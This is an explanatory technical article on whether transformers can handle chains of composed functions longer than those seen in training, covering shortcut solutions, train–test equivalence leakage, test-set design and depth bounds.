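# Extrapolating to longer chains of composed functions than a transformer saw in training

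## What it means to handle a longer chain than any in training

Composing functions means applying them one after another, with each output becoming the next input. Much everyday reasoning works this way. To name the spouse of a song's performer, one looks up the performer and then that person's spouse. Researchers train transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on such chains and then test whether they can also answer chains with more steps than any in the training data. Any training set has a maximum chain length, often because of cost, and users will still bring longer problems.

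Two functions on the letters a, b, c and d are enough to fix the terms:

| Input | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | d |
| b | a | c |
| c | d | b |
| d | b | a |

Both are bijections, meaning that different inputs go to different outputs and every letter is an output, so each function can be undone. The chain f, g, f, g takes a to c, then to b, then back to a, and finally to d. It contains two different functions but four steps, so its chain length, k, is 4. A hop is a single step, in which the model looks up what the next function does to the current value. The training length, K, is the length of the longest chain in the training data. If a model trains only on single functions and pairs, K is 2, and f, g, f, g is two steps longer than any chain it trained on. Experimenters sometimes pad short chains with an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and this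 padding does not count towards k.

The same item can come in two formats:

| Format | Prompt | Output of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | f g f g a | d |
| Step-by-step | f g f g a | c b a d |

In the direct format, the model outputs only the final result, while in the step-by-step format it also outputs every intermediate result. The functions here are listed in the order they are applied, but some datasets reverse them to match the mathematical notation g(f(g(f(a)))).

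The prompts above only name f and g, so the model must have memorised the two tables in training. Functions learned this way are called in-weights functions. If the prompt also spells out the tables, f and g are in-context functions, and the model can find each entry in the text. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the in-weights case with the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, a model has to retrieve first John Lennon and then Yoko Ono from its weights.

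### What a transformer does with a chain

A transformer works on tokens, the pieces a preprocessing program cuts text into. In the example, every letter and every function name is one token. The network keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the position that holds the current value c can look up the name of the next function, g. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, and its weights act as a memory that turns "g applied to c" into b. With in-context functions, attention also has to find the entry for c in the table of g.

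Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, observed this division of labour in transformers trained on step-by-step chains of bijections. In a one-layer model, attention went to the name of the function to apply and the value to apply it to. In deeper models, they read off a provisional answer after each attention and feed-forward sublayer. Its accuracy jumped after feed-forward sublayers but rarely rose after attention.

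The layers run in a fixed order, and their number is the depth of the network. One run of the input through all of them is a forward pass, and it yields one output token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again to produce the next. A chain of four steps in the step-by-step format therefore gets four forward passes, and each can read the previous result as text. In the direct format all four hops have to happen inside a single pass, in successive layers, so the depth limits how long a chain can be. (The word causes trouble in this literature: Kohli and colleagues, among others, also use "depth" for the number of hops.)

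### The table-lookup task

In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) introduced the task that most of these experiments build on. They wanted to know whether a network that has to apply two functions in a row learns the functions and a way of combining them, or memorizes the answer to each case. They made the functions trivial so that all the difficulty would lie in combining them. Each function was an arbitrary bijection on the eight three-bit strings (000, 001 and so on). There are 8! = 40,320 such bijections, with no pattern to discover, so a network can learn one only by rote. Every output is also a valid input to every other function, so chains can have any length.

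The number of answers a network would have to memorize grows quickly with chain length. Eight tables on eight strings have 64 entries in total. Chains of two tables have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 answers, and each further step multiplies that number by eight. A network that applies the tables one after another needs to store only the 64 table entries.

Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a running state. The training data included intermediate results and covered all eight tables and all 64 pairs, but omitted two of the eight inputs for each pair. On the omitted inputs, the networks averaged 19.6% correct. A control group, for which the names in the prompt had no consistent relation to the tables, scored 4.56%. About 2% of the 50,000 networks got more than 80% right, so they could learn a compositional solution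 but rarely did.

Even the successes were limited, because the networks did not generalise well to pairs that the experimenters left out of training entirely. Liška and colleagues concluded that the networks treated the prompt for a pair as one indivisible name. Such a network cannot compute a chain of three, because the name of that chain never occurred in training. The researchers tested no chain longer than two and left longer ones to future work.

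Other researchers took this up, and longer chains became the usual test on the task. According to *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022), standard transformers reach perfect accuracy when the test chains come from the same distribution as the training chains, but fail when the test chains are longer.

### New combinations, longer text, more steps

Liška and colleagues held back a few inputs, which is a mild test because the model has already seen the chain in training. There are three kinds of harder test, and publications often mix them. The first combines the functions in a new way at a familiar chain length. The second lengthens the text without adding steps. The third uses chains with more than K steps, and only this kind tests extrapolation to longer chains.

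Suppose the training data contain the functions f and g singly and the pairs (f, f), (f, g) and (g, f). Then (g, g) is a new combination of length 2. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues call success on such items systematicity, a term from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks. The stock example is that anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Success on chains longer than any in training is productivity, which Hupkes and colleagues connect with Humboldt's remark that language makes "infinite use of finite means".

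A model can handle every chain of two functions without being able to handle a chain of three. For example, a network might have one stage that applies the first function in the prompt and another that applies the second. It would answer every pair, including g, g, but it would have no stage to apply the last function in f, g, f.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately by training small transformers on chains of one length, then testing them on unseen chains of that length and on chains of other lengths. Step-by-step models were near-perfect at the training length, but at other lengths they did well only close to it. Pruthi and colleagues point out that Ramesh and colleagues had combined the two tests by padding chains with identity functions, so some of the "new" chains differed in length and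 some did not. When one accuracy figure covers both kinds of chain, success on new combinations can hide failure on longer chains.

A model can also handle longer chains but fail on new combinations of functions. Csordás and colleagues tested this with the neural data router, a modified transformer that answers longer table-lookup chains perfectly. They divided the functions into two groups. When neighbouring functions in training chains always came from different groups and each test chain used only one group, mean accuracy was 34%, and none of 25 training runs got above 95%. When they trained on single-group chains and tested on alternating ones, the mean was 75%, and about a third of the runs got above 95%. In a failed run of the second kind, the network had built two different internal codes for the same symbol, depending on which group's function had produced it. Functions from one group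 had never received the other group's code as input, so they could not process it, and the network's ability to apply many functions in sequence did not help.

Longer prompts pose a separate difficulty from longer chains. If a prompt lists twenty tables instead of two, the chain f, g stays the same length, but attention has to select the right entries from many more, some at positions that never mattered in training. A model may manage this and still fail to carry out one more hop, or it may repeat hops reliably but fail on long prompts.

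*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests language models on logical proofs of varying length and shows how badly proof length and context length can be confounded. In the original data, a longer proof always came with a longer context, and the correlation between the two was 0.97. A regression on four models attributed nearly all of the accuracy loss to context length, with a coefficient of −1.48, against −0.15 for the number of proof steps, which was not statistically significant. From that analysis alone, extra steps would seem to have almost no effect on accuracy. A second version of the data kept each problem's context the same regardless of the number of proof steps. The coefficients were then −0.54 for context length and −0.36 for proof steps, both significant. *seqBench* (2025) separates the two factors by design, with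 one control for the number of actions a solution needs and another for the share of distracting facts.

When the functions are stored in the model's weights, a longer chain adds little to the prompt. The prompts of Kohli and colleagues consist of a starting entity and one token for each relation, so a ten-hop question is only five tokens longer than a five-hop one. Their test of longer chains also draws on the same pool of facts as the training chains, so it changes almost only the number of steps. A separate test covers facts that the model had seen only in isolation.

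### Two explanations for a failure

A model that answers chains up to length K but fails at K + 1 may be unable to represent the longer computation, meaning that no setting of its weights would make it carry out that many hops in the given format. Or a suitable setting may exist that training did not find. This can easily happen with short chains, because a model can fit them without learning the general rule. With two functions f and g, four letters as inputs, and K = 2, there are six chains and 24 answers. Memorizing those answers gives the same perfect score on the training data as learning to apply the next function until none is left, and the two differ only on chains of three or more. The remedy for the first problem is a deeper network or more forward passes, and the remedy for the second is different data or a different training method.

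Liška and colleagues had already found that a recurrent network can compose tables, though ordinary training seldom produces weights that do so. In a separate experiment, they dictated the network's internal state during training so that it worked through its prompt like a small machine with a list of pending tasks. They then trained its outputs on single tables only. The network answered 96% of all single and paired items correctly.

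Ramesh and colleagues report a similar gap for transformers. They proved that a transformer with as many layers as the chain has functions can, given the right weights, answer new compositions in the direct format. The transformers they trained had twelve layers for chains of five functions, but still failed on new chains after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 possible ones. This experiment tested new combinations rather than longer chains, so it does not settle what happens beyond K.

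In *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (2018), Hupkes, Singh and colleagues trained recurrent networks with attention on single tables and pairs, with an extra training signal for where attention should go at each step. These networks generalised well to unseen pairs, but on longer chains their accuracy dropped rapidly and their attention spread out over the input. When the researchers supplied the correct attention pattern from outside, accuracy was almost always perfect, even on very long chains. So the part of the network that applies a table and passes on the result still worked on longer chains, but the part that finds the next function in the prompt failed. The experiment doesn't show whether other training could have got the attention mechanism to produce the right pattern at those lengths.

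Correct answers on long chains also need scrutiny, because a model can produce the right letter without following the chain. This is easy with f and g. Applying f twice has the same effect as applying g once, so the chain f, g, f, g has the same effect on every letter as a single g.

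## Choosing functions so that a long chain cannot be answered by a shortcut

The functions f and g make a poor test because a model can answer every chain of them by adding. If the four letters are arranged on a circle in the order a, c, d, b, each f moves the current letter one place and each g moves it two. Four places make a full turn, so f, g, f, g moves the letter six places, which has the same effect as a single g. A chain of any length is therefore equivalent to one of only four functions, which move the letter zero, one, two or three places. With K = 2, the training data already contain all four, so longer chains add no new functions: f moves the letter one place, g moves it two, f followed by g moves it three, and g followed by g returns it to its starting place.

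A model that had learned to add up the moves could answer chains of 100 functions without looking up any intermediate values. Its success would not be evidence that it can carry out 100 hops, and it would fail on functions that cannot be combined by addition. To measure hops, an experimenter has to choose functions that allow no such shortcut, and then check that the trained model has not found another.

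### Functions that collapse

Transformers are well suited to this kind of counting. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers track a state that each input in a sequence changes by a fixed rule. A chain of functions has this form, with the current value as the state and the function names as the inputs. A single layer can track a counter that wraps around, like the circle of four letters, because attention adds up all the moves at once and the feed-forward part takes the remainder.

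Shallow transformers also learned such shortcuts in ordinary training on a wide variety of tasks, but the shortcuts tended to be brittle and often failed on sequences longer than those in training. A test built on cyclic shifts can therefore mislead whether the model passes or fails, because the model may be adding the shifts, well or badly, instead of composing them step by step. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is still an open question when training leads a transformer to such algebraic shortcuts rather than to step-by-step composition.

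Some sets of functions have no known shortcut that works at a fixed depth. Liu and colleagues show that a fixed number of layers is enough whenever the task is solvable, meaning that it breaks down into wrap-around counters and memory cells that an input can overwrite. The set of all bijections on five symbols is not solvable. For tasks that contain it, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can follow chains of every length, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Every choice of functions on four symbols is solvable, so a test meant to rule out shortcuts needs at least five symbols and preferably many more.

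Many-to-one functions, which send several inputs to the same output, allow another shortcut. In the extreme case, a function sends every letter to a, so a model can start from the last such function and ignore everything before it. Functions that merge only some inputs can have the same effect after enough steps. *Iterating Random Functions on a Finite Set* (Goh, Hitczenko and Schmutz, 2018) calculates how many steps this takes when each step applies a new function drawn at random from all functions on n items. If two starting items have led to different values so far, the next function sends both values to the same item with probability 1/n, and they can never separate after that. With m different values left, m(m − 1)/2 pairs could merge, so the number of values falls quickly at first and slowly towards the end. Adding up the average waiting times gives about 2n steps until every starting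 item leads to the same result.

If each step applies a new random function to 200 items, it takes about 400 steps for every starting item to lead to the same value, but after 40 steps only around ten of the 200 values are still possible. The last 40 functions of a longer chain likewise have only about ten possible outputs, whatever value enters them. A model that had learned the combined effect of those 40 functions could answer correctly at least one time in ten without using the starting item or any earlier function. These numbers are only a guide, because experiments usually reuse a few functions instead of drawing a new one at each step.

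Information loss can also keep a model from learning the functions properly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained a transformer on chains of bit-string operators, with certain pairs of operators held out. Accuracy on the training chains was 88–94% whichever pair was held out, but accuracy on the held-out pairs ranged from 28.2% for a right shift followed by "exclusive or" to 73.2% for "exclusive or" followed by "or". A right shift discards the last bit, so different inputs can give the same output. The paper's explanation is that an approximate version of such an operator can fit the training chains and still be wrong for the held-out pair.

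Padding with the identity function creates duplicates even when all the other functions are well chosen. In one design, Ramesh and colleagues filled five slots, each with one of the same four bijections or the identity. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 sequences. Since the identity does nothing, two sequences that differ only in where the identities stand have the same effect. The number of distinct functions follows from removing the identities and counting what is left:

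| Functions left after removing identities | Distinct chains | Ways to place each chain in five slots | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| 4 | 256 | 5 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Total | 1,365 | | 3,125 |

So there are at most 1,365 distinct functions, and fewer if, for instance, one bijection undoes another. If an experimenter trained a model on a random 80% of the 3,125 sequences, about two thirds of the rest would have a duplicate in the training set. The model could answer those by learning to ignore the identity, without composing anything new.

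### How much a direct model gains from equivalent chains

Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences of functions composition equivalent if both give the same output for every input in a chosen set. They define the degree of shared equivalence between a training set and a test set as the percentage of test sequences that are equivalent to at least one training sequence. At 0%, every test sequence has an overall effect that is new to the model, and at 100%, none does.

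Their experiment compares two sets of six functions on strings of letters. The first set is random bijections of the alphabet, which replace each letter of a six-letter string according to a lookup table. On 1,000 random strings, no two sequences of these bijections had the same effect. The second set is string operations: sorting the letters, shifting each letter one place along the alphabet, keeping only the vowels, returning the most frequent letter, joining two strings, and joining them without repeated letters. Different sequences of these operations often give the same result. For example, sorting a string does not change which letter is most frequent, and sorting a single letter does nothing, so sorting and returning the most frequent letter give the same result in either order.

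A chain used each function at most once, which gives 30 possible chains of two functions and 720 of six. In the same-length tests, the models trained on 80% of the chains of one length and answered the remaining 20%. For tests at other lengths, and for some of the same-length tests, the researchers padded the chains with identity functions. The transformers had three layers, and an answer counted only if the whole output string was correct. In the direct format, the results ranged from complete failure to near-perfect scores:

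| Functions | Test chains | Identity padding | Accuracy on unseen chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bijections | Same length as in training | No | 0% at every length from 2 to 6 |
| Random bijections | Same length as in training | Yes | Near-perfect |
| Random bijections | Other lengths | With or without | Complete failure |
| String operations | Same length as in training | No | Substantial, especially at lengths 4 to 6 |
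| String operations | Same length as in training | Yes | Near-perfect |
| String operations | Other lengths | Yes | High near the training length, falling towards zero further away |

For bijections at the same length, identity padding alone raises the score from zero to near-perfect. Six bijections and one identity can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 sequences, which form 720 groups of seven that differ only in where the identity appears. After a random 80/20 split, the chance that all six equivalents of a given test sequence are missing from training is 0.2 to the sixth power, or about 1 in 16,000. The model has therefore almost always seen the same composed function in training, with the identity in a different position. Padding does not help at other lengths, because a chain with a different number of bijections has a different overall effect.

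The models reached 100% on their training data and 90–100% on new strings put through familiar chains, so the zeros do not come from a failure to fit the training data. A three-layer network scored zero even on chains of two, and a twelve-layer network showed the same pattern, so the zeros are probably not due to too few layers either, though that would be a plausible explanation for chains of six alone.

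To isolate the effect of equivalence, Pruthi and colleagues took the string operations at length six and varied how much the two sets shared. They ran every pair of chains on 1,000 random inputs and linked two chains if their outputs matched often enough. All chains connected by such links, directly or through others, formed one class. They then moved chains between the training and test sets to raise the degree of sharing while keeping the sizes constant. The result depends on how many outputs have to match before two chains count as equivalent:

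| Share of outputs that must match | Accuracy with 0% shared classes | Accuracy with 100% shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The model scores highest under the strictest definition of equivalence. If two chains must agree on 95% of inputs to count as equivalent, a pair that agrees on 80% can be split between training and test. The two chains count as different, but the model can get most of the test answers right by reusing what it learned from the training chain. When the threshold is 1%, even chains that overlap weakly stay on the same side of the split, and accuracy on the test chains falls to 4%. A check for exact duplicates would have missed most of this leakage.

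Accuracy does not rise in proportion to the share of test chains that have an equivalent in training. In a related series of runs, it was 0.4% when none did, 10% when half did, 45% when 70% did and 78% when all did. One equivalent is often not enough. In the experiment with bijections and one identity, the models needed to see four or five of the seven versions of a chain before they could answer the others. Some classes of string operations had only four to six members in all. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that shared equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for success in the direct format.

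The effect also appears in larger pretrained models. Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed the same rise after fine-tuning on the string operations. In a more realistic test, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They chose nine functions, each with six implementations. When four of the six were in the fine-tuning data, accuracy on the other two rose substantially. Accuracy on functions with no implementation in the data rose only slightly overall, although it did improve for a few of them. The programs also differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and the researchers do not claim that equivalence explains the entire gain.

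### What this means for earlier successes

These results are a reason to re-examine any success in the direct format where test chains counted as unseen only because their sequences of function names were absent from training. Pruthi and colleagues propose a stricter definition: a test chain is new only if its overall effect differs from that of every training chain. Success with padded chains or overlapping string operations may shrink or disappear under this definition. Tests of extrapolation need the same check, because a longer chain can have the same overall effect as a shorter one, as f, g, f, g does.

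Their broader claim that direct models fail on every new overall function is too strong. Ramesh and colleagues had paired 25 bijections, which change the symbols in a string, with 25 permutations, which change the order of the symbols. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, a direct model could answer the rest, although each pair has a different overall effect. The two operations act on separate properties of the string, so a model can learn each without passing the result of one to the other. When both functions were bijections, the second lookup depended on the result of the first, and a direct model trained on 500 of the 625 pairs failed on the remaining 125.

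Pruthi and colleagues also offer two explanations for the modest but non-zero direct scores that Ramesh and colleagues reported for chains of five bijections. One is that the reported average covers all 3,125 sequences, including those in training. This is convincing, because a model that had only memorized 2,000 of them would score 64%. The other explanation, that identity padding created equivalent chains, does not fit this experiment, because each of the five slots had its own four functions. Moving an identity to another slot therefore changes which functions can fill the others, so no two sequences reduce to the same chain. The count of 1,365 distinct chains applies only to the design in which Ramesh and colleagues used the same four functions in every slot.

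The zeros for bijections do not show what a direct model would do if it had learned each function separately. Each model trained on chains of a single length, always more than one function, so it never saw what one bijection does on its own. Nor did any model train on all lengths up to K, as in the usual test of extrapolation. The longest chains had six functions and no repeats. The choice of functions also matters for how many hops a model can learn from final answers when it sees the single steps too.

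### An apparent success at 80 hops

Kohli and colleagues nearly reported a much larger success that depended on a shortcut. They train recurrent-depth transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times in one forward pass, on chains of relations between entities. The training data include all the single facts, and the model outputs only the final entity. In an early version of the dataset, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops still had high accuracy on chains of 80. Taken at face value, this result implied that the models resolved several hops in a single layer.

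To find out how, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state and measures the effect on the output. They ran the model on a 60-hop question that it answered correctly and on a random question of the same length, and stored the internal states from both runs. Then they repeated the first run many times, each time inserting one state from the second run at one position in the prompt and one layer of one repetition. They recorded how much each replacement changed the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer.

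Disturbing a relation had large effects mainly in a short stretch at the end of the prompt. If the model had followed the chain from the start, disturbing an early relation would have changed every later value and therefore the answer. The model had learned which entity usually follows from the last few relations and relied little on the rest. The published analysis shows one 60-hop example, so it does not establish how often the model worked this way. The data made the shortcut possible because when a relation leads from many entities to the same one, as with the many-to-one functions above, a few relations in a row can nearly determine the result.

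Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut with what they call a permutation constraint. For each of ten relations, they shuffled the list of 200 entities and linked each entity in the original list to the one at the same position in the shuffled list. Each relation is therefore a random bijection, and the ten relations together give 2,000 facts.

If the starting entity is equally likely to be any of the 200, so is the value after each bijection, including the value that enters the last five relations. Those five relations together are also a bijection, so the final value is equally likely to be any of the 200 too. A model that uses only the end of the chain can therefore get no better than 1 in 200 accuracy, however much of the end it has memorized. Models still extrapolated under this constraint, but to a different extent. One trained on up to 12 hops reached 19 hops.

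Requiring bijections does not remove every shortcut. The functions f and g are also bijections, so a model that sees only the last few functions in a chain cannot guess the answer, but it can still add up the moves. Only the random shuffling makes such simple relationships between the functions unlikely.

### A checklist for the test set

The following four checks catch the shortcuts described here. None is enough alone, because a model that adds up moves would pass the last check, and a model that reads only the end of the chain could pass the second.

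1. Use random bijections on a large set of symbols, and draw each one independently. The eight three-bit strings of the original table-lookup task are too few for long chains. They allow 40,320 bijections, but eight tables already form 8⁶ = 262,144 chains of six steps, so many different chains must have the same effect. With 26 letters or 200 entities, the number of possible bijections is so large that accidental duplicates are rare.

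2. Make sure that no test chain shares its overall function with a training chain. For lookup tables this is cheap: work out the complete table of inputs and outputs for every training chain, then search the list for the table of each test chain. Partial agreement matters too. Two unrelated random bijections on n symbols agree on one symbol on average, so agreement far above 1/n is a warning. If the design needs identity padding, remove the identities before comparing the chains, and keep all versions of a chain on the same side of the split.

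3. State the chance level for the scoring rule in use. Ramesh and colleagues averaged accuracy over the six symbols of each output string, with ten possible symbols, so random guessing scores 10%. If the whole string has to be right, as with Pruthi and colleagues, guessing on the same data would succeed once in a million. It also helps to state what a model could score by ignoring part of the chain. With ten relations and 200 entities, a model that sees only the end of the chain is right 0.5% of the time. One that follows everything except the first relation has at most ten candidates left and can get about 10%.

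4. Change an early function and see whether the answer changes. Take a long chain, replace its first function with another and leave the rest as it is. If the functions are independent random bijections on n symbols, the correct answer changes in all but 1/n of cases, or 199 times out of 200 with 200 entities. A model that reads only the end of the chain will keep giving the old answer. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* reports a similar test in which random values replaced the inputs one at a time. Replacing an input to the first operator changed 62–74% of the predictions, and replacing an input to the second changed 69–71%. With many-to-one operators like these, some correct answers stay the same after a replacement, so the experimenter has to calculate the expected rate from the data. A changed output is also not necessarily a correct one, so the test should count how often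 the model is right both before and after the replacement.

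## How many steps fit into one forward pass

When the functions allow no shortcut, depth limits how long a chain the transformer can handle in the direct format, but the limit also depends on how the layers divide the work. A twelve-layer transformer can handle about twelve functions if each layer applies one. If the transformer instead works on different parts of the chain at the same time and then combines the results, twelve layers are in principle enough for 2,048 functions. This second method needs a particular kind of prompt, so the limit in an experiment depends on the prompt as well as the network.

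### One lookup per layer

Suppose a model has memorised the functions f and g from the earlier example, and the prompt is a f g f g, with the starting letter first. In the first layer, attention copies the a to the position of the first f, and the feed-forward part applies f to it, which gives c. In the second layer, attention copies the c to the position of the first g, and the feed-forward part applies g to it, which gives b. The second f cannot act before the third layer, because its input is the b that the second layer produces. Each hop needs its own layer, so this prompt takes four layers and a chain of k hops takes k layers.

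In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) find that a transformer needs L + 1 layers to compose L functions given in context. One layer brings the starting value to the position that outputs the answer, and each of the other L layers performs one lookup.

Trained models can work through a chain of facts in order across their layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with two to four hops and all the facts stored in the weights. They then took a model that had mastered four-hop questions and trained simple classifiers to identify the intermediate people from the internal state at each layer. The first person in the chain appeared in shallow layers and the later ones in deeper layers. The number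 of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the paper gives a theoretical lower bound suggesting that this growth may be unavoidable.

A layer can perform two hops at once if it has memorised the combined effect of every pair of functions, so one hop per layer is not a strict limit, but this takes a lot of memory. The dataset of Kohli and colleagues has ten relations on 200 entities, which make 2,000 single facts, 20,000 two-hop facts and 200,000 three-hop facts. Each extra hop per layer multiplies the number of facts by ten, and the network would have to learn them all from its training data.

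### Doubling: eight functions in four layers

A network can save far more layers by starting on the second half of the chain before the first half is finished. The input to the second half is not yet available, so the network computes the second half's output for every possible input, then selects the correct output once the first half is done.

Take the chain f, g, f, g, f, g, f, g with the starting letter a. Suppose the prompt gives a full table for each of the eight steps, with one position for each table entry, and every position can attend to every other. Eight tables with four entries each make 32 positions. Let (3, b) be the entry for input b in the third table.

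1. In the first layer, every position records the result of its own entry. Position (1, a) holds c, because f turns a into c.
2. In the second layer, every position looks up its current result in the next table. Position (1, a) holds c, so it attends to (2, c) and copies the b it finds there, which is the result of the first two functions. In the same layer, (3, b) works out that the third and fourth functions turn b into d.
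3. In the third layer, every position looks two tables further on. Position (1, a) holds b, so it attends to (3, b) and copies d, the result of the first four functions. In the same layer, (5, d) works out that the last four functions turn d into a.
4. In the fourth layer, (1, a) holds d, so it attends to (5, d) and copies a, the result of all eight functions.

The scheme works for any eight tables, since it doesn't use the regular pattern in f and g. From the second layer on, each layer joins two stretches into one twice as long, so the stretches cover 1, 2, 4 and then 8 functions. When k is a power of two, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough. That is 7 layers for a chain of 64 and 11 for a chain of 1,024, and each additional layer doubles the maximum chain length.

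*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction to prove a theorem. The task in the paper is somewhat harder, because a memorised bijection is applied before each table given in the prompt. The paper's k counts pairs of a bijection and a table, so a chain with k = 8 contains sixteen functions but still needs only four layers. In the first layer, the position for input j attends to the table entry for the memorised function's output on j. Without memorised functions, that layer would be unnecessary, and three layers would be enough for eight tables.

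The construction saves depth but needs more width, which is the number of values the network keeps at each position. It uses kN(3 + log₂ k) values per position for tables with N entries. For k = 8 and an alphabet of 26 letters, that is 1,248 values at each of 208 positions.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a similar construction for a task called k-hop induction heads. Each hop goes from the current letter back to its previous occurrence, then to the letter after that. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so the first hop leads to that b. The b before that one is followed by c, so the second hop leads to c. A transformer can do k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), only one attention head per layer, and a width that does not grow with k.

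They also trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks from 0 to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns resembled the intermediate steps of the construction. Training included all these hop counts, so the experiment measures how many hops a model of each depth can handle, not how far it extrapolates.

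### What doubling requires of the prompt

The scheme needs a position for every entry of every table, where the network can store partial results. A prompt that only names its functions, such as the nine-token prompt f g f g f g f g a, lacks these positions. Doubling would require the position of the fifth function to hold the combined effect of the fifth and sixth functions on every possible input, since the actual input is not available yet. For 200 entities, that table takes about 1,500 bits. The feed-forward part would then have to merge two such tables into a third, entry by entry. Memorising the merged tables in advance is not practical either, because ten relations form 100 pairs, 10,000 chains of four and 100 million chains of eight.

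This problem does not arise in Wang and colleagues' construction, because the order of the memorised functions never changes. The third memorised function is always the same, so the weights of the first layer can encode it. In most tests of chain length, however, the prompt determines which memorised function comes next. One hop per layer is therefore the more realistic estimate when the functions are in the weights and the set of symbols is large.

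Doubling may not work even when the tables are in the prompt. Many prompts list each table once and then name the chain, for example the tables of f and g followed by f g f g a. Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, which use causal masking, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The position with the entry "f turns a into c" therefore cannot depend on the chain that comes after it, including whether f or g is next. It could prepare for every possible continuation, but with ten functions there are 10 continuations of one step, 100 of two and 10,000 of four. This rules out the simple version of doubling, though it does not prove that such prompts need one layer per hop.

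### Lower bounds

The schemes so far give a sufficient number of layers. Proving that fewer layers are not enough takes a different kind of argument, and each known result holds only under certain assumptions.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies whether one transformer layer can compose two functions when both their tables are in the prompt. The proof uses three imaginary people. Faye knows the table of f, Grace knows the table of g, and Xavier has to find f(g(x)) for a starting value x that all three know. Faye and Grace can send Xavier messages but cannot communicate with each other. Grace only has to send g(x). Faye does not know g(x), so she cannot tell which entry Xavier needs and has to send her whole table. There are nⁿ possible tables on n items, so this takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, at least two tables produce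 the same message. These tables disagree on some input, and if g(x) is that input, Xavier cannot tell which answer is right.

A single attention layer faces the same limit. Each attention head gives the query's position only a weighted sum of the information in the tokens of f. With H heads, d values per head and p bits per value, f contributes H(d + 1)p bits, where the 1 stands for the total weight. If this is less than n log₂ n, the layer must make mistakes. Its error rate, averaged over all functions and queries, is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p is the number of missing bits.

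A layer with twelve heads, each with 64 values of 16 bits, can carry 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. A table of 10,000 items takes about 133,000 bits, so a single layer of this size must be wrong at least 30% of the time. A table of 200 items takes only about 1,500 bits, and the theorem applies to this layer only when the tables have more than about 1,200 items. It therefore leaves open whether one layer could compose two functions for the small tables in most experiments.

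The limit applies to the standard attention layer, and other designs can avoid it. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) constructs a block that performs m lookups in succession and proves that one such block of width 4m + 7 can compose m functions. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism to avoid the limit.

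Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound for more than one layer, the first that does not rely on an unproven conjecture. In their task, a decoder-only transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions if Hdp is at most n to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is now the number of tokens in the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a very small network is enough. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) adapts the proof to models that mix standard attention layers with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation.

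The assumption about size is extreme, however. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so the prompt must have at least (Hdp)²⁵⁶ tokens, which is about 10⁷⁷ even if Hdp is only 2. The theorem proves that making up for one missing layer takes a very large increase in width as prompts grow, but it doesn't imply that a particular two-layer model will fail on a prompt of a few thousand tokens.

### Why these bounds are compatible with doubling

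This bound is compatible with the doubling scheme, which handles eight functions in four layers, because the two results concern different prompts and different attention rules. In the doubling scheme, position (1, a) attends to the second table, then the third and then the fifth, so information always flows from later functions to earlier ones. The model of Wang and colleagues allows this because it has no causal mask, and they point out that the bound for decoder-only transformers does not cover their model.

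Doubling is still possible under causal masking. If the prompt lists the last function's table first, the first function's table comes last, and its positions can attend to all the others. The task of Sanford and colleagues works under masking for the same reason, since every hop leads to an earlier point in the text. If the tables are listed in the order the functions are applied, (1, a) can no longer attend to the second table. If the functions are bijections, though, an entry in the second table can attend back to the one entry in the first table whose output matches its input. The stretches then grow backward, toward the first function, and one more lookup finds the stretch that starts with the right letter.

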